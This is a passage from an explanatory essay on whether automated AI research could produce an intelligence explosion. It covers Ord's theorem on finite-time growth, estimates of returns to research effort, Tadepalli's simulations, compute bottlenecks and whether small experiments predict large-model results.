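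The continuous equation is a good approximation while each loop brings only a small gain. It breaks down near the date at which its solution becomes infinite, because there it requires gains to compound faster than any loop can finish.

Ord's theorem states exactly when a process made of steps reaches infinity at a finite date. It does so if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
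2. Ability grows without bound as the loops continue.

Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about infinitely many steps. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so ability is still finite then. If they add up to four years, for example, all the loops finish within four years, and by then ability has passed every finite level. Larger gains per loop therefore can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

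Two examples, based on Ord's, show how odd the boundary is. In both, ability starts at 1 and the first loop takes a year.

- The nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A. After four loops, or just over two years, ability is a number with more than 600 digits. It never becomes infinite.
- The nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. Ability becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but at year 100 it is still only about 500.

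Anyone living through these two processes would find the one that stays finite far more explosive, so whether a model reaches infinity is a poor guide to how disruptive the process would be.

The theorem is also why Ord wants people to track generation time as well as doubling time. A loop that takes one month and doubles ability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two months and quadruples it. If the gain per loop keeps growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity.

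### Solomonoff's loop, with and without a floor

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an early model of a loop that speeds itself up. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of making computers faster, and every doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which the AI works. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so both computer speed and the amount of AI labour become infinite at year 4.

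In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He also included yearly spending on more machines. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at starting prices, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices account for most of the growth.

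Like Ord, Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite, since his equations depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. But he thought the effective size of the scientific community could plausibly become at least 100 times as large within those 11 years, and he compared the result to receiving a century of inventions in one year.

If no doubling in Ord's version could take less than 3 months, which is about how long a large training run can last, the first four doublings would still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, or 3.75 years in total. After that, every doubling would take 3 months, so there would be four a year and computers would become sixteen times as fast each year.

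| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a floor of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two versions are identical until the floor takes effect. After that, growth is only exponential, at a rate that depends heavily on the floor. A floor of six months would allow a fourfold gain each year, and a floor of one month would allow more than 4,000-fold. Halving the floor squares the yearly gain, so a modest error in estimating how short the loop can become makes an enormous difference to the forecast.

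This calculation assumes each loop doubles speed. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If the gain per loop kept increasing, growth could stay faster than exponential even with the floor.

Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short self-improvement loops can get. Some loops take only seconds, but they change just a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of improvements. Longer loops may get much shorter but still need some minimum time for training or manufacturing. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled a system that repeatedly shortens the training of its successor, and Ord notes that they didn't suggest this could go on indefinitely.

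### Ceilings and phases

Ability may also have a ceiling. Ord describes several points where an intelligence explosion might stop early, though many discussions assume it would continue until AI was about as intelligent as anything could be.

Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game if its opponent had a big enough advantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic events. Its resources would also be limited, because our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading beyond it would be slow.

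Technology could limit self-improvement before physics does. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best algorithm that could run on the same chips. Training data also lacks a great deal, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Self-improvement might even stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

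An intelligence explosion that ended at the limits of neural networks on silicon could still produce superintelligence, but there would be no reason to assume the result would be all-knowing or perfectly rational. Explosions that started from different systems might also end at different levels.

A simple way to model a ceiling is to subtract a brake from the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

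Here K is the ceiling on ability. When ability is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. At half the ceiling, growth is half as fast, and at the ceiling it stops. The curve looks exponential at first and then levels off, forming an S shape.

The course of events Ord finds plausible includes both a minimum generation time and a maximum level of ability. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches its maximum.

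In the example with a 3-month floor, suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level. The loops stop shortening after 3.75 years. Growth then continues at machine speed for about four years, until the system reaches half the ceiling and slows markedly. Most of the total gain comes during this exponential period, after the acceleration has ended.

Progress could speed up dangerously without the curve changing shape. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires years of advances within months or less.

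### How the measure changes the answer

None of these equations defines A. Researchers don't agree on a definition of intelligence, and even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide how much better one system is than another.

The same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, as with the chess ratings in Thorstad's argument. A claim that AI ability is growing faster than exponentially therefore means little unless the scale has a practical meaning of its own.

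Claims about infinity depend less on the choice of scale. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But a measure with a maximum stays finite even if another measure without one becomes infinite.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Evaluators find this length by fitting a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

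An agent with a fixed 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work has a time horizon of about 6.6 hours. At 1% the horizon is about 69 hours, at 0.1% it is about 693 hours, and at zero it is infinite. Across that range, the agent's hourly reliability rises only from 90% to 100%, and it may have learned nothing except how to do one kind of task dependably.

Ord compares an infinite time horizon to the infinities in the physics of black holes. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which quantities became infinite at both the edge and the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the infinity at the edge came from the coordinates he used. An infinite time horizon could similarly come from the choice of measure.

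Actual time horizons are also rough estimates. One of the main researchers behind them warned in a January post (METR, 2026) that people often overstate their precision. METR had too few long tasks for Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical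 arguments.

Many economic models avoid defining intelligence by letting the variable A stand for efficiency. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because it produces more researchers of the same quality instead of more intelligent ones. These models probably understate what AI could do, since real systems could become more intelligent as well as more efficient. But efficiency can also rise without other abilities improving. Even with unlimited compute, current training methods might not produce a system that is good at work whose quality no program can check.

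### What a finite stretch of data can show

Suppose that Hanne, the engineer at a frontier company, records ten doublings of some measure of AI ability, and the first takes 12 months. The tenth takes about 11.3 months if the power in the equation is 1.01, and about 12.8 months if it is 0.99. Only the process with the higher power ever reaches infinity, yet after roughly ten years the only sign of this is a difference of about six weeks in the length of a doubling. Measures of AI ability are too noisy to show such a small difference reliably.

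Perfect measurements wouldn't settle the question either, because the pattern can change outside the range that anyone has measured. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to a power of 2, at which the population would become infinite in a finite time, as in the 1960 projection that Thorstad cites. The pattern fit most of human history but eventually stopped holding.

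Accelerating growth is not a reliable sign that a measure will become infinite at some date either. If a measure rises by 10% one month and 20% the next, and its growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it goes up about 300-fold in a year but remains finite at every future date.

A finite stretch of data can still show that progress has sped up and, after the fact, that years' worth of advances took place in months. If it shows that doubling ability more than doubles the rate of improvement over a wide range, that is evidence that growth will continue to accelerate, though Ord considers this evidence limited.

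Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes a recent speed-up in AI research as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report how long each loop takes, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which software checks a model's answers. If those times kept falling, the acceleration could continue. If they stopped falling while the gain per loop stayed the same, growth would become exponential, at a rate that depended on the length of the loop.

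## Whether each improvement pays for the next

If AI ability A grows according to dA/dt = kA^p, its percentage growth rate rises over time when p is above 1 and falls when p is below 1. Better AI does more research, which raises p, but good ideas get harder to find, which lowers it. Economists have long measured how quickly ideas get harder to find in older industries, and some now apply the same methods to AI.

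### Rising effort in older industries

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared how fast several technologies improved with how fast the research behind them grew. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same pace took more and more research. Thorstad's figure that doubling chip density took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971 comes from this work.

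The 18-fold rise in research effort is weaker evidence against self-improvement than it seems, because it amounts to only a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period. Research effort had to rise by only about 14% per doubling of density to keep up the pace. If denser chips had supplied all the labour for chip design, each doubling of density would have doubled that labour, far more than the next doubling needed. But people did most of the design work, and denser chips don't create more engineers, so progress didn't accelerate in this way.

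Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured effort by research spending, which covers equipment as well as people, so the returns to adding people alone would be lower. Even so, the chip figures show that diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Acceleration depends on whether an improvement adds more research labour than the next one requires.

### When AI supplies the labour

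Most estimates for AI use a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form, it is:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and c is a constant. The power λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling their number doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate one another's work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI agents to have the same problem, with more agents bringing more loss and repetition.

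The power β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would double A at regular intervals. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes that staff 32% longer than the last.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A measures how cheaply a model runs, a company that doubles A can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Labour is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

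dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

The power p is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. This is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, which has the same threshold.)

As an example, let λ be 0.5 and let the first doubling after full automation take 12 months.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
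| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Labour needed to make the next doubling as quick | 1.74 times as much | 2.30 times as much |
| Labour available after a doubling | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Each doubling compared with the one before | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

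If β is 0.4, each doubling supplies more labour than the next one needs, so the next takes less time, whereas at 0.6 it supplies too little and the next takes longer.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 13% less time than the last instead of 7% less.

### Estimates from past research

Nobody can observe λ and β directly. But if efficiency and research labour have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6.

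Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in each. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Davidson and Tom Houlden made another estimate from computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one from chess programs.

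Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares most of these figures and adds a new one:

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
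| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the compute needed to run a model | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for their three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, and their widest range is 0.38 to 2.71.

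Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three areas to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. The averages, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, imply that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. On these figures, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

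This date depends on λ and the starting pace of progress as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if extra colleagues made each researcher more productive. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. If efficiency starts out rising threefold a year, it doubles every 7.6 months instead of every 4.5, and the tenfold speed-up would take about six years with λ at 0.5.

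The estimate is too cautious because Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts from today's pace. Eth and Davidson expect full automation to make progress much faster immediately, before any further acceleration. The case for acceleration after full automation is stronger than the case for any particular date.

The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. They come from years in which companies were rapidly adding chips, so some gains that researchers credit to better methods may have depended on more compute. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates cover only pretraining, and including later improvements to the same models would make r higher. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on which neighbouring fields are included. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software can't improve forever.

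A more basic problem is that these are returns to human research, and AI labour may run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' returns diminished much more slowly, with each further 1% of speed costing about $2,500 by the researchers' estimate. The agent's results come from a single run, and a better model might get further before it stalls. But if each generation of agents quickly exhausts the ideas within its reach, adding more copies will do less than one would expect from the human record.

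### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The Jones model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. To avoid this assumption, Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute can do. Unlike in everyday usage, a model that starts writing better code with the same compute has gained efficiency rather than capability, because AI could already write code.

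For a software intelligence explosion, AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and its total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns have to be above 1. In the long run, the lower return determines how fast progress goes.

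In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. Hanne's project went at most ten times as fast when her agents did nine-tenths of it instantly, but that limit assumes extra work on the automated parts can't make up at all for a shortage of her own work. Tadepalli assumes it partly can. Under his central estimate of how much it can, automating nine-tenths of research would raise the limit to about 370 times the human-only rate. If AI then took over half of the remaining tenth, the limit would rise another sixfold.

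To estimate the return on efficiency, Tadepalli combines four earlier studies, with half the weight on one that tracked the cost of running openly available models. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that study found that the compute needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year. The other half of the weight is on three studies of training. The weighted average is an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at frontier companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

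The estimated return depends heavily on the choice of studies. The study of running costs alone would give a return of 1.36. One of the training studies would give about 0.1, because it found that most improvements in training between 2012 and 2023 helped only as companies used more compute. Without those improvements, efficiency rose only about 9% a year. That matters for a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because companies kept scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods.

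To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He credits 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. However, the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would have given a return of about 1.4, much closer to 1.

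METR's tasks may also not resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with those that companies report for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect Tadepalli's result, which depends on the horizons' growth rate, not their length. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons between June and October 2026. If real horizons doubled only about every 15 months, and Tadepalli's other central figures were right, the return on capability would fall to about 1.

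Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion happens | 49% |
| Only the return on capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only the return on efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which an explosion happens, given the ranges he chose for the inputs. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and the data are too noisy for a precise forecast. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This suggests that progress is more likely to stall because AI labour doesn't become cheap fast enough than because AI can't learn enough of the tasks.

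The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. It also can't describe full automation. It treats AI with better research judgement than any person as just a cheaper way to do a task that AI could already do, so it can't describe an explosion driven by that kind of judgement.

### How much AI adds to research now

An r above 1 doesn't mean that progress is already sustaining itself, because people still supply much of the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much extra research today's companies get from a slightly better model. Their measure of AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The calculation follows one trip round the loop:

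1. More research makes AI more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and r is 1.
2. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable. Going by how scores rise with training compute, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points have to more than double research effort. That takes an increase of about 15% per point.

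Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI tools helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably smaller.

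In other words, making AI 1% more efficient currently adds about 0.56% to research effort, whereas the Jones model assumes it would add 1% under full automation. Because the current figure is lower, r can be above 1 while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. The figure should rise towards 1% as AI takes over more of the work.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes r is exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and a 9% gain would be enough. With the estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, it would be about 19%. The calculation also covers only more efficient training. In an extended version, Cunningham and colleagues add the benefit of running AI researchers more cheaply, which could push the loop over the threshold even if more efficient training alone didn't. Because the NanoGPT agent stalled, they suspect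 this effect is weak at the moment.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate and found no strong diminishing returns so far.

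### Why Naam finds a larger shortfall

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their figures imply a factor of only about 1.8.

The same model gives both answers if the inputs differ. The fourfold productivity gain is the higher of two self-reported figures that Cunningham and colleagues list. The other comes from a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They note, too, that making staff more productive raises total research output by less, because research also needs compute. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If productivity gains count only in proportion to that share, the shortfall becomes three times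 as large:

| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | How much stronger the loop must be, if research rises equally | How much stronger, if staff count for a third of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 times | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 times | 22 times |

Naam's range of 5 to 10 is close to the model's result for a twofold to fourfold gain when staff account for a third of research. It also overlaps with the result for the METR survey when staff account for all of it. Lower inputs like these could explain the difference, but this is an inference from the model, not a reconstruction of Naam's calculation.

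The lower productivity figures are at least as believable as the fourfold one, so a shortfall of 5 to 10 times is a reasonable reading of the evidence Cunningham and colleagues used. But that estimate describes the loop while people still do much of the work. It is weaker evidence about full automation, where efficiency gains would translate much more directly into research labour. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

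### The missing measurements

Tadepalli thinks the most useful missing number is how fast frontier models are becoming more efficient to run. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his simulations end in an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains end in an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A frontier company could measure these gains by recording how much compute each new model needs to complete the same set of research tasks equally well.

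Estimating r requires data on how fast research effort is growing, as well as efficiency figures. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI for research. They found no public data on the last of these. OpenAI's share of research compute going to internal coding agents has increased 100-fold, so an estimate based only on headcount could badly understate the growth in research effort. Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the training compute of models released since 2024.

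Measuring the strength of today's loop requires knowing how much more research people get done when their AI model is slightly better. Existing surveys mostly cover how much AI helps compared with having none. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit of extra capability with a randomised trial. Hanne's employer could run one by giving some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much research they get done.

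A company could test whether extra labour would still help on a fixed stock of chips by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A cheaper but less reliable option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

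## What could hold AI research back

Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, describe what extra labour achieves if everything else it needs keeps pace. Automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, time for training runs, training data, and the judgement to choose good experiments. A shortage of any of these could slow progress even if r were well above 1.

### Chips for experiments

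Researchers usually can't tell whether a machine learning idea works until they have trained a model with it, and that takes compute. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. But they thought AI could learn much more from the same chips, for instance by designing better experiments or running them at a smaller scale. Overall, they thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

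How much a shortage of compute would slow AI research depends on whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. Drivers and cars are complements, because a taxi firm that keeps hiring drivers without buying more cars will soon be unable to carry any more passengers. Labour and weedkiller are substitutes, because a farmer who runs out of weedkiller can pay people to pull up the weeds. In AI research, labour replaces compute whenever someone thinks of a way to avoid an experiment that needs a lot of compute.

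Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips:

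| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | almost 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 2.58 | 35 times | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and staff of 2.58, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies bought so much more compute per employee that wages fell as a share of costs. We would expect this if compute and staff were substitutes.

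Their second model uses the same data but counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models were growing quickly, so experiments of a fixed size may have become less informative about them. If experiments have to grow along with the models, the price of each one rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

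The two results therefore differ because of one assumption, about whether useful experiments have to grow in step with frontier models. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but a fixed advantage doesn't change the elasticity. Researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from tests that are smaller relative to frontier models. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-size training by the same proportion.

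Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, although the second model is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. In the first model, calculating compute prices another way lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

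There is some historical evidence against the second model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the field as a whole can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress hasn't obviously slowed. However, the leading companies also spent much more, so each may have kept running as many of these experiments as before. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries economists usually study. He thinks there is a good chance that compute would slow a software intelligence explosion only in its late stages.

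### Whether small tests predict large models

Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a crux is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Several recent experiments bear on this question.

The most encouraging results come from *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), in which Lourie, Cho and colleagues studied scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Earlier researchers had found these laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues traced this to poor tuning, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable law. When they tried 256, a law fitted to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters accurately predicted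 the error of a model about eight times the size of the largest of them.

They then tested the method on the old design question of where to put the layers that keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle this. Small experiments gave the accepted answer using about as much compute as it takes to train a handful of models with a billion parameters.

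But Lourie and colleagues already knew which design was better, and they had to use judgement to reach that answer. One way of extending their curves made the inferior design look better at large model sizes. Small errors in the curves grow quickly the further the curves are extended, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one they trained. The method also fails for research on training data, because it works only if models with the same error have the same abilities, which is true only when the data stay the same.

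Small tests may be less reliable for post-training. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on models of several sizes, using school mathematics problems. Of the five methods tried at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the best at the smaller size was the worst at the larger size, and vice versa, so a company relying on the small test would have picked the worst method for the larger model.

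However, part of this reversal comes from how the answers were marked. At the larger size, the winning method led by 9.4 percentage points when answers had to be in exactly the right format, but the lead almost disappeared when other formats were accepted. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small tests can mislead than that they usually mislead.

The history of the field also suggests that scale matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructed to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. However, an improvement that helps mostly at large scale may still show up in small experiments, since the first transformers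 were themselves tiny by today's standards.

On this evidence, automated researchers could probably do a lot of useful work on network designs with small models, but they would still need large experiments to confirm the results. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take more resources to check.

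Frontier companies could settle much of this from their own records. They could compare the gain predicted from each small test with the gain in the full-size model, and see whether the predictions get worse as the difference in size grows. They would also have to scale up a few ideas that failed the small test, to find any good ones they had wrongly rejected.

### Time

Some work has to be done one step at a time, however many researchers or chips a company has. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important example. The longest now take three months or more, and researchers at Epoch AI expected them to stop getting longer by around 2027. A company that trains one new model after another can finish at most four such runs a year. For it to make five years of progress at today's pace in a single year, each of the four models would have to be as large an advance as 15 months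 of research now produces.

Smaller experiments involve waiting too. Researchers often need one result before they can design the next test, and extra chips let them run more tests in each round but not more rounds. If millions of automated researchers started work at once, they could all be waiting for the same results. Estimates of r don't settle how much this matters, because they come from a period when research teams grew far less than that.

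Companies can avoid waiting for long training runs by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, as they already do. If each round made the model a better researcher, it could help improve itself several times between large training runs. But nobody knows how many rounds a model can go through before it stops improving.

More efficient training could also shorten the loop, but a company would have to choose between shorter training runs and larger gains. Suppose automated researchers make training ten times as efficient. The company could match its last model in nine days instead of three months, but it already has that model. To get a better one, it could train for three months and get the benefit of ten times as much compute, or train for one month and get the benefit of about 3.3 times as much. Training efficiency usually triples each year, so a tenfold improvement takes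 about two years. Automation would have to speed this up a great deal before loops could become much shorter without reducing the gains.

Neither method removes the minimum generation time, but progress could still be very fast if each generation brought a large gain. A company could test the first method by putting one model through many rounds of post-training and measuring how much better it gets at research each time. If the gains shrank after two or three rounds, long training runs would again determine the speed of progress.

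### Material to learn from

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system already better than they are.

The shortage matters less where software can check a model's attempts, as it can in much of AI research. If Hanne, the engineer at a frontier company, asks an agent to make some training code faster, the agent can change the code, run it and time it. If each attempt takes an hour, the agent could make more than 8,000 in a year. In biology, an experiment on living cells might take six weeks, which allows eight rounds a year. A laboratory can run many such experiments at once, but it still has to wait six weeks for the results.

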